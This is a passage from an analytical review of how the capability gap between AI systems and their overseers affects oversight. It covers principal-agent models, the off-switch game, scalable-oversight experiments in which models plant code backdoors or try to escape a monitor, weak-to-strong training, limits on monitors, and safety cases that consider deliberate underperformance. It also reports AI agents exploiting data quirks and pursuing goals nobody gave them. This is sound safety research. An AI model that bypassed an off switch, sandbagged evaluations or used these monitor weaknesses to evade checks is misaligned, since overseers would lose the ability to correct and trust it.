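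Carlier and Davidson also looked for models in which the agent is more intelligent than the principal. After searching extensively and talking to several specialists in contract theory, they found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. They also concluded that the models are brittle, because small changes in the assumptions can change the best contract and the size of the rents. A result about one kind of job may therefore not apply to another.

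Another problem is that in nearly all of the models, the principal has a complete list of what the agent could do. In many threat arguments, accidents happen because the designer overlooked something the agent could do. In one of Russell's examples, people ask an AI to reverse the acidification of the oceans, and it does so with a reaction that uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. A model that starts with a full list of actions rules out this kind of accident.

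Hanson objected that critics can accuse any theory of depending on its assumptions. He also argued that real principals are often unaware of what their agents might do, so economists would have had good reason to model this if it made a large difference. His challenge is fair, but the economists Carlier and Davidson consulted thought such models teach little because their conclusions follow almost immediately from their assumptions.

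### What the missing result shows

Hanson states that research hasn't found smarter agents to be more problematic. That would be true even if nobody had looked for such an effect, and the search by Carlier and Davidson suggests that hardly anyone had looked for it.

If a model assumes that the principal and the agent are both perfectly rational, there is no gap in reasoning between them. Such a model covers only one of the three settings in the test from the first section, and it can't show what happens when the gap is very large.

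These models show that an agent can reason perfectly without causing a disaster, provided that the principal reasons equally well, knows the available actions and can enforce the contract. This counts against any threat argument that relies only on the agent's absolute ability. It doesn't show that a large gap is safe, nor is the shortage of models with a large gap evidence that such a gap is dangerous.

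Everyday experience offers some guidance, since people hire surgeons and lawyers who know far more than they do and are usually better off for it. But they rely on licensing boards, courts and other professionals to keep these experts honest. To apply this experience to AI, one would have to know how much of the success is due to those checks, and whether they would still work if the adviser were also more capable than the people doing the checking.

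Economists have studied gaps in information much more thoroughly than gaps in ability. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on using AI to support decisions, summarises several of their results. Real authority tends to go to whoever controls the information, even if someone else holds formal authority. Delegating to a better-informed agent is efficient only if the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's. An adviser can also steer a decision by choosing which facts to reveal. All of these results would apply to an AI that knows more than its overseer. But the principal in these models usually knows what information she lacks and draws the right conclusions from what she sees. An overseer who reasons less well than the AI may fail to do either.

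### Principal-agent models of AI since 2025

Recent work on AI agents mostly keeps this focus on information. Rauba and colleagues consider systems in which one AI assigns subtasks to others. The supervising AI can't see everything the others have read, can't interpret their internal workings, and may not see the reasoning behind their answers. The researchers argue that this hidden information, together with conflicting goals, is enough to create a principal-agent problem. Neither condition requires the subordinate to be more capable than the supervisor.

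Researchers disagree about where the conflicting goals come from. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) holds that an artificial agent has no interests of its own, so it doesn't shirk to save itself effort. Instead, the agent goes wrong because people can't write down everything they want, or because it acts on information they never see. An agent told to resolve customer complaints quickly, for instance, may close them unresolved. Rauba and colleagues cite experiments in which language models pursued goals that nobody gave them. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) avoids the question by defining adversarial delegation by the agent's behaviour, regardless of intent. It uses the term for a personal AI agent recommending more expensive products to users it takes to be wealthy, when they haven't asked it to consider what they can afford.

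*Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) is unusual in treating ability as something the agent chooses. A customer pays a supplier for a task but can't see which AI model the supplier uses or how much effort it puts in. If payment depends on performance, the supplier's best choice switches from one model to another at some point, and the paper works out the customer's best contract. The researchers fitted this theory to six pairs of publicly available models on mathematics and general knowledge questions. Simulated customers and suppliers using simple learning rules ended up close to the predicted contracts. The customer's worry is that the agent will be less capable than it could be, which is the reverse of the worry in takeover arguments.

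*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) argues that it can be rational to delegate to a somewhat misaligned agent if it is capable enough, because it can take on better problems than the principal could. For example, if the principal would get 8 from its own best project, and the agent could take on a project worth 100 and deliver 30 of that to the principal, the principal does better by delegating. The paper adds that the agent's greater reach can also lead it into worse problems, in which case even a principal who trusts its decisions might keep the task. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) points out that a more capable principal can also cause problems, since it may overestimate the agent and give it a task that is too hard.

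None of these papers shows that principals generally do worse as the capability gap grows. Whether a capable agent helps or harms the principal depends on its goals, what it can do and what the principal can observe, and a change in the gap can alter the last two.

### The off-switch game

Other researchers have studied when an AI would let a person overrule it. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017) model an AI that is considering one action on behalf of a person. The AI's goal is to benefit her, but it is uncertain whether the action would do so. It can act immediately, bypassing her off switch; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the AI off.

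If the human overseer never makes a mistake, waiting for her decision is at least as good for the AI as its other options. She allows the action when it is good for her and blocks it when it is bad, which also serves the AI's objective. Waiting is strictly better as long as the AI thinks the action might be either good or bad for her, so even an AI that is almost certain of its plan has a reason not to disable the off switch.

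People do make mistakes, of course. Suppose the action is worth +1 with probability p and −1 otherwise, and the person makes the wrong choice with probability e whichever it is. If the AI waits, a good action goes ahead with probability p(1 − e) and a bad one with probability (1 − p)e. The two options are then worth

waiting: p(1 − e) − (1 − p)e = p − e

acting: p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

When p is above one half, acting is better than switching off, so the AI chooses between acting and waiting. It waits only if p − e is greater than 2p − 1, which means e must be less than 1 − p, the AI's own chance of being wrong if it acts. The AI therefore defers only to someone less likely to be wrong than it is. The last column of the table shows its choice when the person errs 10% of the time.

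| AI's confidence that the action is good (p) | Value of acting | Highest human error rate at which it defers | Value of waiting if she errs 10% of the time | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.20 | 40% | 0.50 | Waits |
| 70% | 0.40 | 30% | 0.60 | Waits |
| 90% | 0.80 | 10% | 0.80 | Indifferent |
| 95% | 0.90 | 5% | 0.85 | Acts |
| 99% | 0.98 | 1% | 0.89 | Acts |

When p is below one half, the AI's best guess is that it should switch itself off. Its chance of being wrong if it does so is p, so by the same rule it waits only if e is less than p.

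A safety argument based on this game therefore depends on the capability gap. With p fixed at 90%, the AI waits for a person who errs less than 10% of the time, is indifferent at exactly 10%, and bypasses anyone who errs more often. The relevant ability, however, is only that of judging whether this action is good for this person. An AI could be far better than her at chemistry and still have good reason to ask before digging up her garden.

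The rule applies to each decision separately, so an AI that is better on average may still defer on the cases it finds hard. In the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, the AI did better than people overall but worse on the sentences where it was least confident, so under this rule it would defer on those.

Whether an AI should defer depends on the stakes as well as the error rates. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) gives a general formula in which good and bad actions can differ in size. If a bad action would do 10 units of harm instead of 1, an AI that is 95% confident will defer to a person who errs up to about 34% of the time, compared with 5% before. If it would do 100 units of harm, the AI won't act on its own. It defers if the person errs less than about 16% of the time and otherwise switches itself off. An AI that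 correctly understands how bad the worst outcome would be can therefore have good reason to defer to someone less accurate than itself.

The original paper has a more realistic picture of human error, in which people rarely make mistakes when much is at stake. It represents the AI's beliefs about the action's value as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The AI's incentive to wait is then

σ² × (how strongly her choice responds to the action's value) − |μ| × (the chance that she overrules the AI's best guess)

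An AI has more reason to wait for a person's decision when it is unsure and her choices are informative, and less when it expects a large benefit or loss and she might overrule it for no good reason. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so an off switch within the toddler's reach would make the journey more dangerous.

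If designers try to solve this by making the AI less confident than its evidence warrants, it will keep asking when it should be acting, or give up on useful actions. The paper finds that the resulting loss is greater when the AI has more options.

### Objections to the game

The model assumes that the AI's only aim is the person's good, and it relies heavily on this. An AI with a different aim gains nothing from her judgement about what is good for her, so even a person who never errs gives it no reason to wait. Premise 3 of the takeover argument says that developers will fail to produce an AI with the intended aim, and the game doesn't address that premise. (Other designs for accepting shutdown don't depend on uncertainty about what people want.)

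An AI with the right aim can still misjudge how likely it is to be wrong. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) constructs cases in which errors in the AI's programmed reward function remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command. In the example above, suppose the AI is 95% confident in a type of action that is good only 60% of the time, and the person errs 10% of the time. The AI acts without asking, which has an actual expected value of 0.2, when waiting would have been worth 0.5. Its behaviour depends on its own estimate of the capability gap, so an overconfident AI can bypass an overseer whose judgement is better than its own.

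If the AI's confidence is justified, however, bypassing the human overseer is good for her on average. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a result by Milli, Hadfield-Menell and others that an AI acting on an imperfectly rational person's underlying preferences can serve her better than one that follows her literal instructions. People who want an off switch that always works therefore want something other than what this AI maximises. They may be right to want this, since they usually can't tell from outside whether the AI's confidence is justified.

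Neth (2025) raises two further doubts in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*. The AI might not value learning, in which case the information in the person's choice gives it no reason to wait. And an AI that does value learning might not be certain that it would learn what people prefer.

The game also has only one round and treats the person's decision as the only source of information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an AI with other sources might disable the switch, investigate, and then decide. The model also assumes that waiting for the person's decision doesn't reduce the payoff. If waiting reduced it by 0.05, an AI with 90% confidence would defer only at error rates up to 5%, rather than 10%.

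Wängberg and colleagues model a person who errs as someone who occasionally wants the opposite of what is good for her. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) find this counterintuitive in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*. In their model, she compares options with some noise, so she may confuse two similar risotto recipes but will rarely choose a terrible one over a good one. They confirm that an AI will leave the off switch alone only if it is uncertain about her preferences. Noise of this kind favors deference, because she makes most of her mistakes where they matter least. But this assumes that she can see how much is at stake, and she may not be able to if the AI proposes a long program that she can't follow.

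Hidden information causes trouble even if the person reasons perfectly. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give an example in which a person wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows whether the deletion code is old or new. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

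| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits for the human to decide, she allows the code on version 2.0, where it is worth 2 on average, and blocks it on version 1.0, where it is worth −1. The overall average is 1. If the AI instead runs old code without asking and waits only when the code is new, the average rises to 1.75. This is because old code is worth running on average, and waiting would let her block it on version 1.0, where it works well.

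In this example both sides reason perfectly and want the same thing, so closing the gap in reasoning doesn't guarantee that the AI will defer. Garber and colleagues prove that the AI can always defer without loss if the person knows everything relevant that it knows. If the AI instead has all the relevant information she has, it never needs to defer. Otherwise, giving the person more information or the AI less can make the AI defer less. If the AI could tell her everything it had observed, she could safely make every decision herself, but allowing only limited communication can make the AI defer less than it would with none.

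## How the success of oversight changes with the gap

The off-switch game takes the overseer's error rate as given. Many threat and safety arguments also depend on how that rate changes as the capability gap grows. Researchers have tried to measure this by having weaker AI systems oversee stronger ones. The weaker systems stand in for human overseers because they are cheap to run thousands of times and come in many sizes, so an experimenter can choose the gap.

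### Ratings for overseeing and for escaping oversight

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Joshua Engels, David Baek and colleagues (2025) treat oversight as a game. One player is an AI that tries to get something past an overseer, and the other is the overseer trying to prevent it. They rate the players on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. If the AI's rating is A and the overseer's is O, the overseer wins with probability

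1 / (1 + 10^((A − O) / 400))

Players with equal ratings each win half the time. An overseer who is 200 points behind wins 24% of games, and one who is 400 points behind wins 9%. (Every 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, so these points are worth much more than those on the team-game scale used earlier for takeover attempts.)

Each model gets two ratings in every game, one for overseeing and one for escaping oversight, because a model may be much better at one than the other. Engels and colleagues then compare both with a rating for general ability from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers.

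"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" models skill at a game as a curve that is flat at both ends. Below some level of general ability, a player can't play at all, like a toddler at chess. Above a higher level, extra ability doesn't help, as with two perfect players of noughts and crosses. In between, skill rises in a straight line, whose slope is the skill gained per point of general ability. The two thresholds are absolute levels of ability, not gaps between the players, so if both players are past the upper one, the AI can become far more intelligent than the overseer without winning more often.

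Engels and colleagues first checked this curve on a counting game. Players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total, and whoever says 21 wins. A player who says 16 can always reach 21 on the next turn, and by the same reasoning 11, 6 and 1 are winning numbers too. The models wrote programs to play the game. Their ratings roughly followed the expected curve, and greater intelligence no longer helped a model once it had found this strategy.

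### Four games

Mafia is a party game in which one player secretly belongs to the Mafia and tries to eliminate the other five. Those five are the overseers, who talk each day and vote out a suspect. Models with more general ability did better in both roles, but the overseers' rating rose faster with ability than the Mafia player's.

In Debate, two AI debaters argue for opposite answers to a question over three rounds, and a judge, who is the overseer, picks the winner. The judges' rating rose with general ability, while the debaters' stayed flat. Engels and colleagues expected this, because more capable debaters make a stronger case for the wrong answer but also for the right one. The pattern held on three sets of questions, but on a fourth neither rating changed much.

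In Backdoor Code, an AI plants a hidden fault in a short program, and an overseer inspects the program for one. The AI's rating rose quickly with general ability, while the overseer's rose only slowly. The AI's rating rose mainly because more capable models were better at producing a fault that worked at all. Among working faults, those from more capable models were no more likely to escape the overseer. Most of the rise in the AI's rating is therefore not evidence that more capable systems are harder to catch.

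Wargames is a piece of interactive fiction. An AI at an imaginary company tries to escape, a monitor tries to stop it, and a third model narrates what happens and decides who won. The monitor's rating rose with general ability, and the escaping AI's hardly changed. One possible reason is that strong and weak models tried similar strategies. The narrator may also have shaped the results, since it was always the same model and had habits of its own. (An invented scientist called Dr. Anya Sharma turned up in 12% of the transcripts.)

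### Why the same gap can give different results

The slopes determine how much a gap in general ability matters. Suppose the overseer's general rating is x and the AI's is y, and that both are on the sloping parts of their curves. The overseer's lead in the game is then

a constant + (overseer's slope × x) − (AI's slope × y)

If the two slopes are equal, the overseer's chance of winning depends only on the gap, y − x. If they differ, pairs with the same gap can have very different chances. The table shows the overseer's chance of winning in three made-up games. In each game, an overseer and an AI would be evenly matched if both had general ratings of 1,000, but in every pair shown, the AI's general rating is 400 points higher than the overseer's.

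| General ratings (overseer, AI) | Overseer's slope 1, AI's ½ | Both slopes 1 | Overseer's slope ½, AI's 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 and 1,400 | 24% | 9% | 9% |
| 1,400 and 1,800 | 50% | 9% | 3% |
| 1,800 and 2,200 | 76% | 9% | 1% |

An argument that oversight gets harder as AI improves, even if overseers keep pace, requires a game like the one in the last column, so it must include a claim about slopes as well as the gap.

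When the AI's slope is zero, as it roughly was in Debate and Wargames, y drops out of the formula. Success then depends only on whether the overseer reaches an absolute threshold, not on the gap between the overseer and the AI. The test with three settings can't distinguish this case from a real dependence on the gap, because it varies only the overseer. Distinguishing them requires making the AI stronger as well and checking whether success changes.

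### Chains of overseers

Several overseers may be able to cover the gap in smaller steps. In nested scalable oversight, people use a trusted model to oversee a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees an even stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each step.

Suppose both slopes are 1. Let G be the final AI's lead over the first overseer in general ability, and D its lead at the game itself. With n equal steps, the formula becomes

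P(n) = [1 + 10^((D − G + G/n) / 400)]^(−n)

If G is 400 and D is 0, the final AI is much more capable in general than the first overseer, but no better at escaping than that overseer is at overseeing. With one step, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 50%. With two steps, the exponent is −0.5, so each step succeeds 76% of the time and both succeed 57.7% of the time.

| Steps | Chance that each step succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
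|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 76.0% | 57.7% |
| 3 | 82.3% | 55.7% |
| 4 | 84.9% | 52.0% |
| 5 | 86.3% | 47.9% |

Each step is safer when it is shorter, but an overseer wins this game only 91% of the time even against an AI of equal general ability. Beyond two steps, the extra chances to fail outweigh the benefit of smaller gaps.

A chain doesn't help if the game gives overseers no advantage. If D is also 400, an overseer and an AI with equal general ability are equally likely to win. A single step then succeeds 9.1% of the time, and two steps succeed 5.8% of the time.

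Engels and colleagues applied this method to their four games, using the slopes they had measured and whichever number of steps worked best. They estimated these success rates for a gap of 400 points in general ability:

| Game | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The fivefold difference in success rate between Debate and Wargames overstates how much safer Debate is. A judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, whereas random play almost never wins the other three games, so at this gap the judge does little better than chance. Wargames has the lowest success rate, even though the AI's skill at it barely rises with general ability, because the overseer starts so far behind.

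These percentages are weak evidence about any real system. The models' general ratings ran from 1,103 to 1,377, a range of 274 points, so a gap of 400 lies outside the data. The estimates also assume that the lines never flatten, although in theory they eventually will. The general ratings come from votes on a chat website, which partly measure which answers people like. The models were also playing a role assigned by a prompt, which is very different from an AI that actually wants to escape and can carry out its plan.

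Engels and colleagues also tested only single steps of oversight. Multiplying the steps' chances of success together assumes that a failure at one step doesn't affect the others, but a model that evaded its own overseer might then be a bad overseer for the next model. The finding that slopes differ between games is more useful than the particular percentages, because designers can aim for a task where overseers start ahead and gain more from general ability than the AI does.

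Repetition also weakens safety arguments that rely on a high success rate. If each round of oversight carries an independent 1% risk of permanently losing control, the chance of still having control falls below half after 69 rounds.

### Training a stronger model on a weaker model's answers

An overseer's mistakes can also do harm during training, when the AI learns from the overseer's judgements. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied this in a 2023 experiment. They trained a small model on correct answers to a task, had it label new examples, and then trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. They also trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers and used its performance as a ceiling for what the larger model could do.

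The larger model consistently did better than its supervisor, an effect called weak-to-strong generalization. If it had only learned to imitate the supervisor, it would have copied the supervisor's mistakes and done no better. The researchers attribute the effect to the larger model already knowing a lot about the task, so that the supervisor's labels only have to indicate what people want from it.

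They measured the effect by the performance gap recovered:

(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 78% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered 18 of the 30 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, or 0.6. A value of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means it reached the ceiling despite the bad labels.

On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the performance gap between itself and its supervisor when the supervisor was roughly as capable as GPT-2, a model from 2019. It recovered nearly 80% with a training term that encouraged it to make confident predictions. Results were poor on predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, the task closest to real alignment work. "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" concluded that training on human ratings would probably scale badly to superhuman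 models without further work.

Because this measure is a fraction, it can stay the same while the loss from weak supervision grows. If a supervisor scores 60% and the student always recovers half the gap, a ceiling of 70% gives a student score of 65%, which is 5 points below the ceiling. A ceiling of 90% gives a score of 75%, which is 15 points below. The student does better with the wider gap, but the loss is also larger. This resembles Hanson's suggestion that losses from delegation grow in proportion to its benefits.

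OpenAI's researchers pointed out two ways in which their experiment may be easier than supervising a superhuman model. A superhuman model will probably know a lot about how people think, which could make it easier to learn to reproduce human errors, while GPT-4 may have had no comparable knowledge of a small model's errors. GPT-4 had also learned from text by people who could do the tasks. No such examples exist for superhuman knowledge, so it may be harder to draw out. The experiment also didn't include a student that was trying to deceive its supervisor, so it is much less relevant to arguments in which the AI hides something than to those in which overseers can't evaluate the work.

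Later work suggests that the size of the gap matters less than the training method and the supervisor. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives mathematical limits on the student's errors and finds that these errors come mainly from the supervisor and from what the training rewards. The supervisor needs to be accurate, and its confidence needs to match its accuracy. Training should also stop before the student learns the supervisor's mistakes.

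People have struggled to find better methods. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried several variations, and only one, a version of the confidence term, showed possible signs of helping consistently. AI agents have since done better in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, which used a supervisor with half a billion parameters and a student with four billion. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods to predict which chat answers people prefer, and recovered at best 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 0.97.

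The share recovered rose from under a quarter to nearly all, even though the two models, and therefore the capability gap, stayed the same. This is good evidence that the size of the gap alone doesn't determine how much performance is lost under weak supervision. It is less clear that the improvement would carry over to larger models. Wen and colleagues tried another of the agents' methods, which had scored 0.78, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, and it improved results by half a point, which is within the noise. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, and they sometimes exploited quirks in the data instead of solving the problem.

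Leading developers may not rely on such methods yet. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of any of them using a scalable oversight protocol in production.

### Shared mistakes and ignored warnings

An overseer catches fewer of an AI's mistakes when the two tend to get the same questions wrong, even if the gap in accuracy stays the same. Suppose an AI gets 10% of its answers wrong and its overseer misjudges 20% of the answers it checks. If their mistakes are unrelated, 2% of the answers are wrong and get through. If the overseer misjudges every answer the AI gets wrong, all 10% get through.

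*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) raises the concern that capable models tend to resemble one another, which makes them worse at checking each other. If so, replacing a weak AI overseer with a stronger one could narrow the capability gap but leave more of the overseen model's mistakes undetected.

People also make some of the same mistakes as an AI. In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, panels of unaided raters did much worse on the questions the AI got wrong than they did overall. Some questions are probably hard for everyone. An overseer who is less accurate overall but finds different questions hard may therefore be the better choice.

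An overseer who receives a correct warning still has to act on it. In *Thinking Out Loud*, Coffey, Odoi and colleagues (2026) had AI models negotiate over a used car. The researchers told the seller to hide a transmission fault that might cost about $6,000 to repair. A small monitoring model read the seller's reasoning and messages, and warned the buyer when it detected concealment.

With the same large seller and the same monitor, the outcome depended on the buyer. A buyer with about 2 billion parameters still agreed to a deal in more than half of 100 trials, and one with 27 billion did so in 59. A buyer as large as the seller, at 235 billion, accepted a bad deal in only about 13. The warnings helped the 27-billion-parameter buyer, which walked away from 41% of negotiations with them and about 8% without them. But a gap in negotiating skill seems to have mattered even after detection had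 worked.

Coffey and colleagues tested only one scenario and didn't check whether the differences were statistically significant. Their monitor also raised fewer alerts about the large sellers than about the smallest one, which could mean that the large sellers concealed less or that the monitor missed more. Of the 60 alerts the researchers audited by hand, 50 were correct, but auditing alerts can't show what the monitor missed.

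### A limit that doesn't depend on ability

The experiments so far vary the overseer's ability. Xu (2026), in the single-author preprint *The Oversight Gap*, instead calculates how well a monitor of unlimited ability could do with the evidence it has. In the example, an AI service with many customers might leak one customer's data to another. The monitor reads a single exchange and either approves or blocks it. Its score, balanced accuracy, is the average of the share of clean exchanges it approves and the share of leaks it blocks, so guessing scores 50%.

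Xu uses a standard result from statistics to show that no such monitor can score more than

½ + ½ × TV

TV is the total variation distance, which measures how different the exchanges from clean and leaking systems look. It is 0 if both produce the same exchanges equally often, and 1 if no exchange could come from both.

For the proof, any monitor can be represented by the set of exchanges it approves. Let p be the chance that a clean exchange falls in that set and q the chance that a leak does. The monitor's score is ½(p + 1 − q), or ½ + ½(p − q). The total variation distance is by definition the largest value of p − q over all sets, so the score can't exceed the bound, however intelligent the monitor is.

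Suppose a customer asks for her delivery address. A leaking system gives her someone else's address 60% of the time and someone's blood type the other 40%. A monitor that doesn't know where she lives can't tell a stranger's address from hers, but a blood type is obviously wrong. TV is 0.4, so the bound is 70%. The monitor reaches it by blocking every blood type and approving every address, which catches 40% of the leaks and approves all the clean exchanges.

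Xu tested nine language models on exchanges like these. When leaks looked exactly like clean answers, the models scored about 50%, the best possible score. When every leak was the wrong type of value, a 20-line program scored 100%, but the models averaged 60.9% and the best reached 70%.

A lack of ability doesn't seem to explain most of this shortfall. When Xu added an instruction to check whether the value was the right kind for the field, the average for seven of the models rose from 58.9% to 83.8%, closing 61% of the distance to a perfect score. The same instruction made no real difference when leaks looked like clean answers.

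More evidence can also help where more thinking would not. In these tests, the monitor could be shown a second run of the same request with a different customer's data present. If the answer changed, it must have depended on that data. The nine models averaged 90.0% when they had the second run and a rule for comparing the two, and 65.8% when they had the second run but no rule. When they only imagined a second run, they stayed at 50.4%. The remedy doesn't always work, though. Xu ran a related test on seven models, about whether a model changes its verdict to please the user, and one of the seven still scored 50% with both the second run and the rule.

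Xu found no sign that more capable models came closer to the bound. The rank correlation between capability and the size of the shortfall was 0.15, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that the two orderings match perfectly. But with nine models, a correlation has to be about 0.7 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The data are compatible with a correlation anywhere from roughly −0.6 to 0.75, so the test could have missed a large benefit from capability, or even a harm. The strongest models that Xu names, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, were well behind the best available by September 2026. And since adding one sentence changed the scores so much, a different prompt might have produced a different ordering.

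The benchmark's history is another reason for caution. Two AI judges, acting as overseers, approved all 40 items in an early version, and both missed a flaw that a simple statistical check later found. The leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs, which gave the models an unintended clue. Correcting this overturned three of Xu's own findings.

The bound is much more certain than the experimental results because it is a theorem. If TV is 0, no monitor can do better than chance, whether the gap is negative, zero or very large. A threat argument based on this limit therefore doesn't need a relative capability term, and a safety argument that relies on a cleverer monitor fails. Outside such extreme cases, ability may matter a great deal. A blood type in an address field is easy to notice, but the difference between a safe program and a dangerous one may be visible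 only to someone who understands both. A more capable AI might also make its harmful behaviour look more like its normal behaviour, which would lower TV and therefore the best score any monitor could get.

### Oversight and capability as a race

All of these experiments capture the gap at one moment. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, a preprint from October 2026, model how it might change if AI systems took over AI research. In their model, A is the capability of AI software and S is the capability of oversight. AI systems do the research on both, with a fixed share θ of their labour going to oversight:

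dA/dt = c × A^(1−β) × ((1 − θ)kA)^λ

dS/dt = c′ × S^(1−β′) × (θkA)^λ′

The constant k converts capability into research labour, and c and c′ set the overall speeds. λ is how strongly progress responds to extra labour, and β is how quickly new discoveries get harder to find. λ′ and β′ are the same quantities for oversight research. If λ is greater than β, better AI speeds up research enough for capability to reach infinity in a finite time, a sign that the model is no longer realistic.

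As that moment approaches, the ratio S/A falls to zero if λ′ − β′ is less than λ − β, settles at a constant if the two are equal, and grows without limit if λ′ − β′ is greater. Li and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 as an illustration, which gives a difference of 0.39. If oversight research had λ′ = 1.2 and β′ = 1.0, its difference would be 0.2 and the ratio would fall to zero, whether a tenth of the labour went to oversight or half of it. If β′ were 0.7 instead, the difference would be 0.5 and the ratio would grow without limit. The share θ affects the eventual outcome only if the two differences are exactly equal, in which case it sets the constant.

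Slowing capability growth doesn't solve the problem by itself. In one example, developers move more and more of the labour to oversight until almost none is left for capability. Capability then grows exponentially and never reaches infinity in a finite time, but the ratio of oversight to capability still falls to zero because oversight research gets harder too quickly.

Li and colleagues warn against reading this as proof that a fixed safety budget is futile. A larger share can still give people more time to intervene, even if it leaves the final trend unchanged. They also describe the use of the ratio to measure whether oversight is adequate as "a modelling assumption, not a theorem about alignment". The model does not represent whether anyone uses the oversight capability that S measures. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) distinguishes between having this capability and using it, and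 notes that companies may forgo oversight they could carry out because of its cost or through negligence.

The assumption about the ratio is doubtful at both low and high values of S/A. In a game like Debate, where the AI's skill doesn't rise with its general ability, an overseer above a certain level could do well even as S/A fell towards zero. In Xu's hardest case, a monitor that reads one exchange would do no better than guessing, however high S/A rose.

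## Where the gap appears in developers' safety cases

Before training or releasing an AI system, its developer has to decide whether the oversight and other protections around it are good enough. A safety case sets out the argument that they are. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers of the most advanced models should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough. Several other industries already use safety cases, but *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) still describes the debate about using them for frontier AI as nascent.

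*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possible arguments into four kinds and illustrates them with a robber and a diamond. The diamond is safe if the robber is an infant who can't walk (inability), if he is in jail (control), if he is firmly committed to obeying the law (trustworthiness), or if a credible security firm vouches that it is safe (deference). Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely on these arguments in roughly that order as AI becomes more capable.

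### Inability

An inability argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Testers have identified the ways in which the AI or its users could cause a catastrophe, and all of them require abilities that certain test tasks measure.
2. The AI fails those tasks, even after training on examples of how to do them.
3. The training would have brought out the abilities if the AI had them.
4. The AI won't gain the abilities while it is in use.
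5. So the AI can't cause a catastrophe.

The tasks are safe substitutes for dangerous ones. For example, to find out whether an AI could support itself on the internet, developers might test whether it can open an account on a site that pays for small jobs. The threshold is absolute, so an AI that really is below it is safe no matter how incompetent its overseers are.

Showing that it is below the threshold is harder. Premise 3 can fail for ordinary reasons, such as too few training examples. An advanced AI might also hold back on purpose, and premise 3 then depends on whether the evaluators can find abilities that the AI is trying to hide. Premise 1 also depends on a comparison. Clymer and colleagues accept that testers will miss some dangerous strategies, so they require the testers to be "sufficiently competitive" with the AI and its users at thinking of them.

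Both comparisons favour the evaluators when the AI is weak. A model that can barely plan is unlikely to hide anything or invent a strategy that specialists missed. Developers can also show that the AI fails much easier versions of the tasks, which leaves a margin for error if they have underestimated it. As the AI approaches the threshold, this margin shrinks and deliberate underperformance becomes more plausible. Clymer and colleagues don't expect inability arguments to work for AI that can automate half of all cognitive work, because such a system would probably have some of the dangerous abilities.

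### Control

A control argument has fewer steps:

1. The developer has placed restrictions around the AI.
2. Neither the AI nor its users can get past these restrictions to cause a catastrophe, even if they try as hard as they can.
3. So there will be no catastrophe.

Premise 2 compares the AI with the measures around it. For some measures, this means checking whether the AI's capabilities stay below a fixed threshold. A thick prison wall, for example, stops a brilliant robber as well as a dull one if neither can break it. But whether a guard notices that a robber is lying depends on the abilities of both the guard and the robber.

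Manheim and Homewood (2025) argue in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* that a person can oversee a system in real time only if she understands it and its output, and can step in before it does harm. They also distinguish two reasons why reviewers miss failures. One is carelessness, in which case a second reviewer may catch what the first overlooked. The other is a capability gap, where the reviewer lacks the understanding to recognise that type of failure and further review won't help.

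Even for a fixed barrier, a developer has to compare the testers' abilities with the AI's to prove that the barrier works. Testers search for weaknesses, and their failure to find any supports premise 2 only if they are about as good at searching as the AI would be. Clymer and colleagues point out that testers have some advantages, since they know what the safeguards are, can try repeatedly, and can use AI tools. But an AI whose work is superhuman might devise plans that no tester would think of.

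To estimate the risk, Clymer and colleagues consider a developer that withdraws its systems the first time it catches one attempting to cause a catastrophe. Let s be the chance that an attempt succeeds and c the chance that the developer catches it. If neither happens, the AI can try again. For an AI that keeps trying, and if the attempts are independent, the chance that one succeeds before the developer catches any is

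s + (1 − s − c)s + (1 − s − c)²s + … = s / (s + c)

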